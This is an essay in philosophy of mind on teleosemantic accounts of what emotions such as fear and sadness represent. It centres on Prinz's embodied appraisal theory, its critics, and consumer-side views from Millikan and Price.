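# Teleosemantic theories of emotional content and whether learning can supply it

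## What it means for an emotion to represent something

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how one thing comes to represent another. They all hold that what a mental state represents depends on functions, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. The function may belong to the state itself or to the systems that produce and use it. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske developed the idea in the 1980s. Philosophers of emotion took it up about twenty years later because it could answer an old question about what emotions such as fear, anger and sadness represent.

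People talk about emotions as though they could be right or wrong about the world. A fear can be groundless, and a man can discover that he had nothing to be angry about. If this is literally correct, then emotions have content. An emotion represents the world as being a certain way, and it is accurate only when the world is that way. According to teleosemantic theories, an emotion has its content because evolution or individual learning gave it a function, such as responding to danger or loss.

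### One episode of sadness

Suppose a woman is sad after hearing that her brother has died. Her sadness is about his death, which philosophers call its particular object, meaning the event or thing that this one episode concerns. If she is sad about a failed exam next month, that sadness will have a different particular object. On the usual view, she responds to both events as losses, and loss is the formal object of sadness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), following Anthony Kenny's work of 1963, defines the formal object of an emotion as the property that a person implicitly ascribes to a thing by having that emotion about it. For fear, the property is danger. Kenny's notion covers verbs in general. Massin gives the examples that only what is dirty can be cleaned and only what is future can be expected.

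The formal object gives the emotion a standard to meet. If the hospital had confused two patients and the brother were alive, the woman's sadness would be just as real, and just as reasonable, since she had good evidence. But it would not fit the facts, because there would have been no loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion separates fit from reasonableness in the same way, using the example of a swimmer who is afraid of a realistic replica of a shark. The swimmer's fear is warranted because the replica looks dangerous, but it does not fit because the replica is harmless.

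(Some sadness seems to have no particular object at all. A person can simply feel low. One option is to treat such moods as having no content. Another, which Peter Goldie defended, is that a mood takes the whole world as its object, in which case even a vague gloom could be accurate or inaccurate.)

What are the formal objects of the other emotions? Philosophers often borrow the answer from the psychologist Richard Lazarus. His term is "core relational theme", and it stands for the relation between a person and their surroundings, bearing on the person's well-being, that goes with a given type of emotion. Lazarus (1993), in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, listed themes for fifteen emotions, among them these:

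- sadness: "having experienced an irrevocable loss"
- fright: "an immediate, concrete, and overwhelming physical danger"
- anger: "a demeaning offense against me and mine"
- guilt: "having transgressed a moral imperative"
- shame: "failing to live up to an ego-ideal"

These themes are relational because whether an event is a loss or an offence depends on what the person wants and believes, not only on the surroundings. Lazarus's example is a married couple who have the same argument but come away with different emotions, because one spouse feels slighted and the other thinks the marriage is in danger. He also had experimental reasons for looking beyond the stimulus. In the 1960s he and his colleagues showed people distressing films, including one of bloody accidents in a woodworking shop, and played some of them a recorded passage beforehand. Viewers who heard that the accidents were staged,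 or who heard a detached commentary, reported less distress than a control group and had lower heart rates and skin conductance. Viewers whose passage stressed the pain and injury reported more distress and had higher heart rates and skin conductance. These experiments support the general point that a person's evaluation shapes the reaction, but they measured only the amount of stress, so they do not show that each emotion has its own theme.

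The evidence for the themes themselves is weaker. Psychologists traditionally tested such lists by asking people what had gone through their minds during an emotion. Griffiths, in *Towards a 'Machiavellian' Theory of Emotional Appraisal*, repeats the worry that the answers may reflect only what people mean by words like "sad". That would be a problem for any theory on which an emotion's content depends on what the emotion actually responds to.

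Zanella (2025) disputes the link to loss in *Sadness is not about Loss*. Anne of Green Gables is sad about having red hair and Bob Cratchit is sad about being poor, but she has always had red hair and he has always been poor, so neither thinks they have lost anything. Zanella proposes that sadness is instead about badness, in the sense of being bad for someone or something one cares about. These cases most directly challenge claims about what sad people think. A teleosemanticist, whose claim is about function, could reply that sadness has the function of responding to losses and that Anne's sadness is a kind of false alarm. But then sadness over friendlessness or involuntary childlessness would also be inaccurate, which is hard to believe. Loss may be too narrow, but it remains the standard example, and the teleosemantic account works the same way if a broader condition replaces it.

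Some philosophers think emotions have no content to explain. Demian Whiting holds that emotions are feelings that have no objects themselves but accompany thoughts that do, and Daniel Hutto denies that emotions represent situations in a way that could be true or false. Jesse Prinz, whose 2004 theory is the best-known teleosemantic account of emotion, has since joined Daniel Shargel in abandoning it. These views have the most trouble explaining why, when someone has run away or lashed out, other people commonly ask whether there really was a danger or a slight.

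### Why reliable causes are not enough

Fire reliably causes smoke, so someone who sees smoke can learn that there is a fire. In this sense smoke carries information about fire. But carrying information is not enough for representation, because a representation can be wrong. If a passer-by sees smoke from a theatre's smoke machine and calls the fire brigade, the passer-by is mistaken, but the smoke has not misrepresented anything. So the fact that losses reliably cause sadness does not show that sadness represents loss.

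Dretske made the point precise with his notion of indication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out. A state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R and certain background conditions, is one. So a state cannot indicate a fire that isn't there, but it must be able to represent one. To represent the world as being some way is to divide the possibilities into those that would make the representation true and those that would make it false, and a state that could never be false makes no such division. A theory of content must therefore leave room for misrepresentation, the occurrence of a state when the condition it represents is absent.

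Simple causal theories, on which a state represents whatever causes it, fail this test. Suppose Joan glimpses a small fox in the dusk and thinks "cat". Her thought should count as an error. But because foxes are among the causes of her cat-thoughts, the theory implies that those thoughts represent "cat or small fox", which makes her thought true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The same problem arises for sadness. Because false news from a hospital can cause sadness, the theory implies that sadness represents "a loss or a mistaken report of one", so the woman whose brother is alive would be accurately sad.

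The causal theory still fails if it counts only a representation's usual causes, as an example from Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) shows. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau supposes, without vouching for the zoology, that the monkeys err on the side of caution and that clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of their eagle calls. This would make sense for the monkeys, since a false alarm only makes them look up needlessly, while missing an eagle may get one of them killed. Yet the call would still mean "eagle", even if eagles were among its rarer causes.

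### Functions, and content from functions

Unlike smoke, the monkeys' call has a function. Teleosemanticists mostly explain functions by past selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped the ancestors of present animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping explains why animals now have hearts. A trait's selected-effects function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected-effects function, and the noise is a by-product.

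Because a trait's function depends on its history, a trait can have a function that it currently cannot perform. A diseased heart that no longer pumps is still supposed to pump, which is why doctors call it diseased. "Supposed to" here refers to what hearts were selected for and has no moral meaning. Nor does a trait have to perform its function often. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of them die without doing so. The most popular alternative theory identifies a part's function with its contribution to what the whole system can do now. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, prefer the historical theory largely because its competitors have trouble explaining how a trait can malfunction. This is a strong reason for a theory of content that aims to explain misrepresentation as a kind of failure to perform a function.

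With functions in hand, the teleosemantic answer fits into one sentence:

A state S represents a condition C if S has the function of occurring when C holds, or of guiding behaviour suited to C.

Teleosemantic theories disagree about what determines a state's content. Dretske looks at when the state occurs, and holds that it represents what it has the function of indicating. Papineau, following Millikan, looks instead at the consumer, the system that uses the state to guide behaviour. On his account, the consumer responds to a state S with some behaviour B, which is meant to serve some end E. The content C is the condition under which B will bring about E. For a monkey's eagle call, B is looking up and E is avoiding capture. Looking up helps a monkey avoid capture when there is an eagle overhead, so the call represents an eagle, whatever prompted the caller.

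The ends have to be fairly specific. Everything in an animal's body ultimately has the function of promoting survival and reproduction, so if that were the end in each case, every inner state would represent much the same thing. Papineau therefore takes a component's end to be the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart's specific function, for example, is to pump blood; if the blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault.

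We can apply the recipe to the bereaved woman. Smith and Lazarus write in *Emotion and Adaptation* that sadness pushes people to seek aid and comfort while they come to terms with a loss. Seeking comfort suits someone who has lost a brother, but it also suits someone who is ill or lonely, so a content read off from this behaviour may well be broader than loss (and closer to what Zanella has in mind). On the occurrence version, the content depends on which condition sadness evolved, or developed, to respond to. The two versions may assign different contents to an emotion, and neither will necessarily match Lazarus's list.

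Griffiths objects to the whole enterprise. On one proposal, every level of fear processing in the brain, from a split-second reaction to a considered judgement, represents an immediate, concrete and overwhelming physical danger because each evolved to respond to such danger. Griffiths thinks this attributes too much content to emotions. An unexpected poke in the back will reliably make someone angry, but the fast process behind the anger cannot combine the idea of a demeaning offence with anything else the person knows, and probably does not contain that idea at all. For Griffiths, Lazarus's themes describe what matters to the organism in its surroundings, which the brain may track using very crude cues.

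Griffiths is probably right about the concepts. But teleosemantic theories usually aim only to specify the condition under which a state is accurate, and they leave open how the creature conceives of that condition. A small child with no notion of irrevocability can be sad at a death, and the sadness can be fitting. Griffiths's point does mean that we can't infer from "sadness represents loss" that the sad person is thinking about loss.

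### Evolution and learning

Natural selection over generations is the least controversial source of functions. It may explain how owls represent voles, but people also represent microwave heaters, traffic lights and television celebrities, none of which existed while human brains were evolving. These examples come from Garson and Papineau, who argue that learning is a second source of functions. Trial and error preserves some behaviours and discards others because of their effects, and they think this is similar enough to selection to create new functions within a single lifetime.

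Emotions need learning as a source of function less often than one might expect. Sadness at losing a phone requires no new function, because it is an old emotion, sadness at loss, directed at a new object. Learning may be needed when the condition represented is itself new. A chess player's fear of losing a match could be ordinary fear, whose evolved function already covers threats of all kinds. But years of play may instead have given the player a state whose function is to respond to something that exists only in chess, such as an exposed king. That function would have to come from learning, because no ancestor could have supplied it.

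Learning matters even more for a system with no evolutionary past, such as an artificial neural network. People ascribe functions to artefacts based on what the designer intended, as when they say that a laptop's trackpad is for moving the cursor. A teleosemantic theory cannot use these functions to explain where content originally comes from, because an intention already has content. It cannot use the meaning that readers find in a network's output either, because that meaning depends on the readers' own mental states. If anything inside a network represents danger or loss in its own right, its function would have to come from gradient training, which adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce a measured error, or from some later learning.

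## The embodied appraisal theory's argument that fear represents danger

Jesse Prinz's *Gut Reactions* (2004) sets out the embodied appraisal theory of emotion. An appraisal is an evaluation of how a situation bears on one's well-being. Lazarus took appraisals to be judgements, so on his view a frightened person has in some sense concluded that there is danger. Prinz thinks an emotion can appraise a situation without any such judgement. On his theory, fear is a perception of changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart, but it represents danger.

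The bodily half of the theory goes back to William James and Carl Lange, who argued in the 1880s that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes that are already under way. James invited his readers to imagine a strong emotion and then subtract every bodily feeling from it. He thought that only a cold, neutral thought would remain. This leaves open why such a feeling should be about anything outside the body. Prinz's answer has four steps:

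1. A mental representation is a mental state that evolution or learning has set up to be set off by something.
2. Two sorts of thing reliably set off emotions: changes in the body, and core relational themes such as danger and loss.
3. Detecting these themes explains why creatures acquired emotions and how they use them. Detecting bodily changes explains neither.
4. So emotions represent core relational themes.

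### Set up to be set off

Prinz takes from Dretske the requirement that a representation must have the function of carrying its information. In his example, wolves and foxes can also activate a person's concept of dogs, but the concept represents only dogs because the person formed it by meeting dogs. It is therefore in error when a wolf activates it. Evolution can also set up a representation. Some cells in the visual system respond to edges and occasionally to thin cracks. Our ancestors passed these cells on because the cells responded to edges, so a cell that fires at a crack misrepresents it as an edge.

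This idea of function demands little of learned states. Prinz says that, in the simplest cases, a person has acquired a state for the purpose of detecting dogs if encounters with dogs, and not with something else, caused it to form. But a callus forms because of rubbing and thickens with more rubbing, and it doesn't represent rubbing. Its function is to protect the skin. A trait has a selected-effects function only if it is there because of something it did, and being formed by the right cause doesn't guarantee that. For emotions, Prinz relies mostly on this more demanding idea, since he appeals to the advantages that emotions gave the creatures that had them.

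He also needs a way of choosing between different descriptions of whatever sets off a state. A frog will snap at a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet from a BB gun. Why say that its detector represents flies, and not pellets, or food, or small dark things in the air? Prinz rules out pellets on historical grounds, since the frog's ancestors never met any. He rules out food in general because crawling insects also feed frogs and may well trigger a different detector. To rule out small dark things he looks at how the frog uses the state. It shoots out its tongue to eat, and small dark things are not reliably edible. (He accepts that some contents, especially a frog's, may stay a little untidy.)

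### What sets off an emotion

Several kinds of evidence suggest that bodily changes cause emotions. Alcohol changes people's moods, and putting on a facial expression can cause a weak version of the emotion it expresses. Studies of people with spinal cord injuries, who receive less feedback from their bodies, conflict. Prinz reports that Hohmann (1966) found duller emotions in such patients, especially those with higher injuries, although sadness was an exception. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) found that patients had intense emotions and rated their fear higher than control groups did. Prinz leaves the conflict unresolved, arguing that neither result would refute a bodily theory because the brain areas that normally monitor the body can become active without input from it. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio calls this an "as-if loop". Such a loop may well exist, but appealing to it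 makes the theory hard to test on these patients.

So emotions respond to the body. In Prinz's terms, they register it, since a state registers whatever reliably causes it. But a state can register something without representing it. For example, a state in the visual system may register a sudden change in brightness but represent the edge of a table, because its function is to find edges. In the same way, a state could register a racing heart and represent something else.

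Emotions also have causes outside the body, but these vary so much that it is hard to see what they share. Many people enjoy dairy products that people in large parts of the world find repulsive. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz reported that the Balinese are disgusted by a baby crawling, because it reminds them of an animal. Saying that fear represents whatever is scary to the person who has it comes close to saying that fear represents whatever causes fear, and then no fear could be mistaken.

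Prinz therefore looks for what the causes of an emotion have in common. His examples for sadness include the death of a child, divorce, a rejection letter, a bad weather forecast and misplaced sunglasses. In every case the person loses something they value. This also explains why different people are sad about different things. A sadist who smiles at a child's death doesn't value the child's life, but he would be sad to lose his freedom to hunt for victims.

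### Why loss and danger do not depend on being noticed

Prinz calls a property response-dependent, in a strict sense, if nothing could have it without someone representing it as having it. Some philosophers think colour is like this, so that nothing would be red if nobody had red experiences, and one might suspect the same of loss. Scariness is arguably response-dependent too. Danger is not, because radiation was dangerous before anyone knew about it. Danger is relational, since what is dangerous to one creature may be harmless to another, but a thing can be dangerous to a creature that has no idea of it.

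Loss is a harder case, because something counts as a loss for a person only if the person values it. Prinz's example is a pet turtle that has died without its owner knowing. The death would be no loss if the owner had stopped caring about the turtle, but if the owner still cares, the loss has happened before the owner finds out. So loss depends on valuing something but not on recognising the loss. Prinz treats surprise similarly, since an event can go against a person's expectations without the person noticing.

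The claim that fear represents danger allows for error, because a fear is then mistaken when there is no danger. If fear instead represented the power to frighten normal people in normal conditions, we would have to say which people and conditions are normal before we could call any fear mistaken, and that is notoriously difficult. Similarly, sadness caused by music or alcohol misrepresents a person's situation if they have lost nothing.

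### Why the danger and not the racing heart

Danger and a racing heart both reliably cause fear, so Prinz needs a reason to think that fear has the function of detecting only the danger. *Gut Reactions* gives several. Knowing that one's blood vessels are constricting is not obviously useful. Such knowledge also wouldn't make sense of why frightened people run away, since danger, unlike a racing heart, is a reason to run.

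Prinz also appeals to decision-making. Damasio studied patients with damage to a lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their memory, IQ and language are intact, but they make ruinous choices, such as trusting the wrong people and letting close relationships fail. Damasio thinks this is because they can't anticipate the emotional consequences of what they do. If he is right and emotions represent only the state of the body, then these patients choose badly because they can't foresee whether their blood vessels will dilate, which is hard to believe. Damasio concluded that an emotion must be a bodily perception plus an evaluation. Prinz thinks a separate evaluation is unnecessary if the bodily perception itself represents a danger or a loss.

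Finally, Prinz compares two imaginary kinds of state. One tracks bodily changes that occur in situations with no importance for well-being, and it is hard to see why evolution or learning would preserve it. The other tracks dangers and losses without tracking the body, and a creature would benefit from having it. He infers that emotions exist because they track dangers and losses.

### How a racing heart can represent danger

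Prinz argues that a racing heart can represent something as complex as "an immediate, concrete, and overwhelming physical danger" without having a complex structure itself. He borrows a comparison from Dretske, a driver's radar detector that beeps when the police are measuring speeds nearby. No part of the beep means "police" or "radar", but the whole beep represents police radar because police radar reliably causes it and someone set it up for that purpose.

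Prinz accordingly reads Lazarus's themes as a list of what emotions represent and not of the concepts inside them. (Since the beep gets its function from an engineer's intentions, the comparison shows only that a simple signal can have a complex content.)

Unlike the beep, fear has some structure, which Prinz explains by returning to the example of dogs. An animal is a dog because of its genome or ancestry, but people recognised dogs by their fur, barking and wagging tails long before anyone had heard of genomes. Prinz calls the property that makes something a dog the real content of the concept, and the features by which people detect dogs its nominal content. Fear's real content is danger, and its nominal content is the bodily changes. Fear represents danger by registering a racing heart, much as the concept of a dog represents dogs by way of fur.

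Suppose a walker comes across a snake. According to *Gut Reactions*, these things happen in order:

1. The walker sees the snake.
2. The sight of it triggers a set of bodily changes, including a faster heartbeat, that prepare the walker to run or fight.
3. A state in the brain registers these changes. This state is the fear.

The bodily changes cause the fear directly, and the snake causes it indirectly. The fear can still carry information about danger if this pattern of bodily changes reliably occurs with danger. Prinz thinks it does, because evolution linked things like snakes, looming objects and screams to a bodily response that helps animals escape.

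Learning can add to these triggers. Prinz cites work by Mineka and colleagues (1984) in which young macaques that saw another monkey recoil from a snake became afraid of snakes, but those that saw a monkey recoil from various other things did not come to fear them. The monkeys seem to inherit a readiness to fear snakes, which experience then activates.

Fear of an exam needs a longer route, since an exam paper doesn't look frightening. Prinz suggests that a child who is already afraid in a dark room thinks "I am in danger". After enough repetitions the thought becomes able to cause the fear by association. From then on, anything that a person judges dangerous can frighten them. (Prinz calls the stored set of triggers for one bodily response a calibration file.)

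### Whether emotions have their own bodily patterns

If fear represents danger by registering a bodily pattern, that pattern must differ enough from those in anger or joy for fear to track danger in particular. The physiologist Walter Cannon denied this in 1927, arguing that fear, rage, fever and even chilliness affect the inner organs in much the same way. Schachter and Singer (1962) gave people adrenaline without telling them what it would do. Those who then received an insulting questionnaire acted angry, while those who sat with a man clowning around acted happy. Schachter and Singer concluded that emotions differ in how people interpret their arousal.

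Prinz points out that both groups of subjects said they were happy when the experimenters asked how they felt. Two people given the same injection also may not stay in the same bodily state once one has been insulted and the other amused.

Prinz's argument allows the same emotion to involve different bodily responses. Laboratory animals sometimes freeze in fear and sometimes flee, and the two reactions may involve different bodily changes. He suggests that the brain stores a prototype for each emotion, which is a set of typical features. Enough of these features must be present, but not all, just as a dog that doesn't bark is still recognisable as a dog.

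Prinz's main evidence is a study by Levenson, Ekman and Friesen (1990), who asked people to pose the facial expressions of six emotions and measured heart rate, finger temperature and skin conductance. Heart rate rose more in anger, fear and sadness than in disgust, and finger temperature rose more in anger than in fear. No change in a single measure was unique to one emotion, but the combinations differed. This is modest support for the claim that emotions are physiologically distinct, because posed expressions probably cause only weak emotions and the study left out shame, jealousy and many others. Prinz conceded in 2004 that there was no decisive evidence that all emotions are distinct in this way.

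If the patterns overlap too much, Prinz loses his explanation of how fear tracks danger. He could still claim that fear represents danger, because that claim rests on fear's function, which some other route from danger to fear could serve.

### Function or usefulness?

Prinz's reasons for saying that fear represents danger rather than a racing heart are mostly about what would be useful, but being useful is not the same as having a function. To show that fear has the function of detecting danger, he also needs the claim that fear exists because it detected danger in the past. He offers this kind of claim as a hypothesis about fear, anger and sadness, and calls his suggestions first approximations.

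The hypothesis is plausible for fear because the reaction is complex, uses energy, and suits the threats our ancestors faced. It is less convincing for sadness, which Prinz says we may have acquired because it lets us register the loss of things we have worked for. Registering a loss helps only if the sad person then does something about it, so the explanation is incomplete until we know what that is.

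Even for fear, Prinz compares only two candidates for what the emotion represents, the racing heart and danger. He makes a good case against the racing heart. But he says evolution wired fear to snakes, large moving shadows at night, loud noises and the like, so fear might instead represent "a snake or a shadow or a loud noise". Prinz could reply that the things on this list have nothing in common except that they tend to go with harm, and that responding to them was useful because of the harm. This seems right to me as an evolutionary explanation, but it may not settle what a psychological state represents.

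Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones (2015), in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, think that fear's function is not enough to make it represent danger. People salivate because salivating helped their ancestors digest food, and the response is fitting only when there is food, but nobody thinks that salivation represents food. Prinz can exclude salivation because he defines representations as mental states, but this does not explain why a function gives content to a mental state and not to salivation.

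Schroeter and colleagues think we should attribute a content to a state only if that content explains something that we can't explain otherwise. Their example is a child who picks ice cream over broccoli because the ice cream tastes sweet. Our ancestors may have evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods are nutritious, but it would be odd to say that the child perceives the ice cream as nutritious. Perhaps it is equally odd to say that a frightened animal represents danger, if a snake-like shape and a racing heart are enough to explain why it runs.

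The best reply is that fear has similar effects whether a snake, a gun or an exam caused it, and danger is what these have in common. This works well for adults, but their fear of an exam often depends on a judgement that the exam is a threat, so their concept of danger may explain the link between fear and danger. The reply is weaker for infants and animals, the cases where Prinz most needs fear to have a content of its own.

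### Does the body react before anything represents danger?

Pineda (2015), in *Emotions, Appraisals, and Embodied Appraisals*, objects to the order of events in Prinz's account of the snake, where the walker's heart races before the fear arises. On this account, the racing heart prepares the walker to run and fear represents the danger, so the walker's body prepares for a danger before anything in the walker represents it.

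Pineda adds that selection favours traits for their effects, not their causes. Fear most obviously benefits animals by helping them escape, and the obvious way for it to do so is by making the heart race. Prinz can't give this explanation, because on his theory the racing heart causes the fear.

Pineda prefers the appraisal theories that are standard in psychology. On these theories, an emotion is a process that begins when a person evaluates whether a situation matters to their goals, whether it helps or hinders those goals, and whether they can cope with it. The evaluation causes the bodily changes and an urge to act, and the feeling comes last.

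Prinz's main complaint about such theories is that fear is often too quick and primitive to involve a judgement. Pineda replies that evaluations can be quick and automatic too. He describes an experiment in which people learned in a game that some colours brought rewards and others losses. They then saw a colour for 200 milliseconds and, after a 100-millisecond pause, a word to classify as positive or negative. They were faster and more accurate when the colour and the word matched. This suggests that they evaluated the colours without deliberating, but it does not show that every emotion begins with such an evaluation.

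Prinz can reasonably answer that fear could have been useful even if it came after the heart began to race. People pull their hands away from a hot stove before they feel pain, but the pain is still useful because it makes them protect the hand and avoid the stove next time. Fear could likewise have been useful by, for example, keeping an animal in hiding once the snake was out of sight. Prinz's theory also includes a "valence marker", an inner command to prolong or end the emotional state, which would give fear effects of this kind.

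But the answer creates a difficulty for Prinz. If evolution wired the sight of snakes and the sound of screams to the same bodily response because both went with danger, then whatever brain state triggers that response was also set up to be set off by danger. By Prinz's definition, it too should represent danger. An appraisal would then precede the bodily changes, as Pineda says, and the feeling of fear would be a second appraisal.

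Emotions caused by a drug or a posed expression fit Prinz's theory more easily, since they seem to skip the evaluation. Pineda suggests that they are either incomplete or arise when the bodily changes activate the evaluating parts of the brain through feedback. He does not regard his objections as decisive. They are better evidence that fear may not be the first state to represent danger than that it doesn't represent danger at all.

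### Can a feeling represent a relation?

Herzberg (2019), in *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?*, accepts that fear is a bodily feeling but denies that the feeling by itself represents danger. He relies on the philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between perceiving and merely sensing. Some bacteria respond to light by moving to the low-oxygen water they need. The light's effect on them and the usefulness of that effect fully explain this response, so we need not suppose that the bacteria represent anything. In vision, by contrast, a plate looks round from many angles although its image on the retina changes, so the visual system must separate the plate's shape from the changing stimulation. Burge calls such abilities perceptual constancies.

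Prinz argues that emotions are perceptions because they occur in a system dedicated to receiving input and because dangers and losses systematically cause them. Herzberg points out that mere sensing can meet these conditions too. Nobody has shown that the system behind emotional feelings has a constancy for danger, so fear might be useful without representing anything, like the bacteria's response.

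This is a good objection to calling fear a perception of danger. It is less effective against the claim that fear represents danger, which Prinz bases on function. He could say that fear is like the radar detector's beep, which represents radar without perceiving it. Herzberg thinks this leaves at best reference, of the kind a name has to its bearer. A teleosemanticist may accept that, as long as fear can still be mistaken. The disagreement is then about whether having a function is enough for representation, a point on which Schroeter and colleagues also disagree with Prinz.

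Herzberg has a second objection that does not depend on Burge. To see that one cup is behind another, a person must see at least one of the cups. Danger is also a relation, between a threat and someone it threatens, but a racing heart doesn't present the threat and may not present the person threatened either. Prinz agrees that a separate state represents the snake to the walker, and that the fear is attached to that state. It is therefore unclear how the fear by itself can represent the relation.

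One answer is that the context supplies what the feeling leaves out. A radar detector's beep means that there is radar near this car, although no part of the beep stands for the car. Similarly, a person's fear could mean "danger to me" simply because it occurs in that person. This answer is harder to apply to Herzberg's example of a parent who is afraid on hearing that their child is in danger. Prinz would have to say that fear represents a threat to something the person cares about, and that the attached thought identifies the child.

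On Herzberg's own account, fear represents danger through the concept of fear, which has places for a feeling, a subject and an object. When a person recognises a feeling as fear, the concept combines the three into a representation of danger. Herzberg accepts the implication that young children and animals probably feel afraid without representing any danger. Anyone who thinks that a toddler's fear of a harmless dog is literally mistaken will see this as a serious drawback.

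### Is the link between feeling and value arbitrary?

The radar detector comparison raises another problem for Prinz. The detector's makers could have chosen any sound, or made it beep only when there was no radar. Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, argues that how an emotion feels is not arbitrary in this way. The way disgust feels seems to make it unsuited to presenting something as beautiful. But if what an emotion represents depends only on its causes and function, the feeling of disgust could have represented beauty just as well. Ballard thinks any theory on which emotions are perceptions of value has to explain why this seems so wrong.

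Ballard argues against the view that an emotion suits a value because of what it moves us to do. On this view, disgust is unsuited to beauty because it makes us recoil. Ballard imagines emotionally inverted creatures, who have the feeling of an emotion without its usual motivation. He argues that the two can separate in real people too. Readers who pity Anna Karenina have an unpleasant feeling like that of ordinary pity, but it doesn't move them as ordinary pity would.

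Prinz can reply that the comparison with a beep was meant only to show that a simple signal can represent something complex. A racing heart is not an arbitrary sign of danger, because it sends blood to the muscles of an animal that may have to run. If fear is the perception of such bodily changes, then a creature with the same changes would have the same feeling, so Ballard's inverted creatures may not be possible.

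This answers the charge that any feeling could have been paired with any danger or loss, but it relies on facts about the body that play no part in Prinz's definition of representation. Prinz himself came to see this as a problem. In a passage that Ballard quotes, Shargel and Prinz object that theories of this type treat mental states as "arbitrary symbols", so an emotion's being bodily makes no difference to its content. They add that one could represent the same content without any bodily change. Ballard rightly says that this is harmless, since anyone who merely believes that there is a danger represents it without a bodily change.

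The claim that fear represents danger therefore survives the arbitrariness objection. But the objection does show that Prinz's definition cannot explain why a state with that content should feel like fear. His best explanation of why the feeling fits the content appeals to what a racing heart prepares an animal to do.

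## Theories that read an emotion's content from the behaviour it drives

Prinz defined a representation by what sets it off and left out the behaviour that follows. Several philosophers think the behaviour an emotion drives helps determine what the emotion represents. This view is appealing partly because behaviour may settle a question that an emotion's causes leave open.

### The indeterminacy problem

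In Prinz's frog example, the state that triggers the frog's snap exists because snapping fed the frog's ancestors. Each successful snap caught something that was a fly, a small dark moving thing and food all at once. This history is the same whichever of these we take the state to represent, so a theory that derives content from history seems to leave open which one it represents. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem.

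Appealing to functions solves the disjunction problem because a mistaken cause, such as the fox that Joan takes for a cat, is not what made the state worth having. It less easily settles whether a state represents a fly, a small dark thing or food, because all three were present when the state performed its function.

Fear raises the same question. An animal that survived by fleeing a snake was also fleeing a predator and a danger. Whether a fear is mistaken can depend on which of these it represents. Suppose a harmless grass snake frightens a walker. If fear represents snakes, the walker's fear is accurate, but if it represents danger, it is not. If fear represents only snake-like shapes, even fear of a rubber snake is accurate.

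Producer-side teleosemantic theories, such as Dretske's, explain a state's content by what the state has the function of responding to. Consumer-side theories explain it by the conditions in which the resulting behaviour succeeds.

Karen Neander defends a producer-side answer in *Teleosemantics* (2006), a volume that Graham Macdonald and Papineau edited. She discusses toads, whose brains sort what they see into things to hunt, things to avoid and things to ignore. She argues that the input to the hunting system represents certain shapes, either small and bug-like or long, horizontal and worm-like. Her reasons are that scientists explain the toad's behaviour by its sensitivity to these shapes, and that the brain states do not carry information about prey as such. She therefore rejects the argument that the input must represent prey because the hunting system needs information about prey. Similar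 reasoning about fear would favour contents such as "a snake-like shape" or "something looming". Prinz's definition is also on the producer side, though he reached "danger" by asking what would have been useful.

A consumer-side theory gives the frog's state a different content. Snapping is supposed to feed the frog, and it does so only if the thing in the air is food, so the state represents food and is mistaken when a pellet causes it. Similarly, running away protects a walker only if there is a danger, whether a snake, a dog or a fire. So fear represents danger, and fear of the grass snake is mistaken.

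But a behaviour's success depends on many conditions. Running from a snake works only if the path behind is clear, and nobody thinks that fear represents clear paths. Each behaviour also suits a particular kind of danger. Running suits a threat that one can outrun, while freezing suits a predator that hasn't noticed its prey. A consumer-side theory of emotion has to explain why fear does not represent these details.

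The two approaches also disagree about learning. Suppose the walker has always run from snakes and now learns to stand still. The same things still frighten him, and only his response is new. On a producer-side theory, this cannot change what his fear represents, because the system that produces the fear still has the function of responding to the same things. On a consumer-side theory it can, if learning can give the new response a function.

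### States that describe and direct

The most influential consumer-side theory is Millikan's. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, explain it in terms of a signal passing between a sender and a receiver that have evolved or developed together. The receiver's function determines what the signal is supposed to correspond to. For example, a honey bee's waggle dance guides the watching bees to food or a nest site. They can do their job only if there is nectar where the dance indicates, so the dance represents nectar there.

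The dance also sends the bees to the nectar. Millikan thinks that many simple representations both describe how things are and direct an animal to do something about it. She calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Humans can separate the two roles. A belief that there is nectar in the meadow doesn't direct anyone to go there, and a desire for nectar doesn't describe where it is.

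Carolyn Price applies this idea to emotions in "Fearing Fluffy", a chapter of *Teleosemantics*. Her example is a person who is afraid of a hissing cat. The person need not believe that the cat is dangerous, but must have some belief-like attitude towards it, which Price calls an emotional appraisal. The appraisal triggers the bodily changes and the behaviour. According to Price, it has a descriptive part, that the cat is very threatening, and a directive part, to avoid injury from the cat by running away, lashing out or hiding. She does not assume that the appraisal is structured like a sentence.

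The theory behind this example is clearer in Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*. A psychological state represents a condition C if it meets two criteria:

1. The mechanisms that produce states of this kind have the function of ensuring that, whenever C holds, a certain type of response follows.
2. States of this kind normally carry the information that C holds.

"Normally" here refers to the past occasions that help explain why states of this kind still exist, and these may have been rare. Price's notion of information is also much weaker than Dretske's, which requires C to be certain given the state. For Price, C only has to be more likely given the state than it would otherwise be. Fear can therefore represent a threat even if most fears are false alarms.

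These criteria deal with the problem of the clear path. Fear is evidence that a threat is nearby but not that the path is clear, so it doesn't represent the path.

Price's account of directive content allows for the variety of behaviour that an emotion can drive. She thinks that only some states have directive content. The signal that triggers an eye blink sets off a fixed response, so it merely indicates that something is approaching the eye. Pain, by contrast, motivates an injured person to choose among ways of looking after the injury, so it makes sense to say that pain represents this outcome as a goal. Fear is similar, since a frightened person may run, hide or lash out, but each of these serves to avoid injury. Because these responses share that goal, fear represents a threat in general, rather than a threat of the kind that one can outrun.

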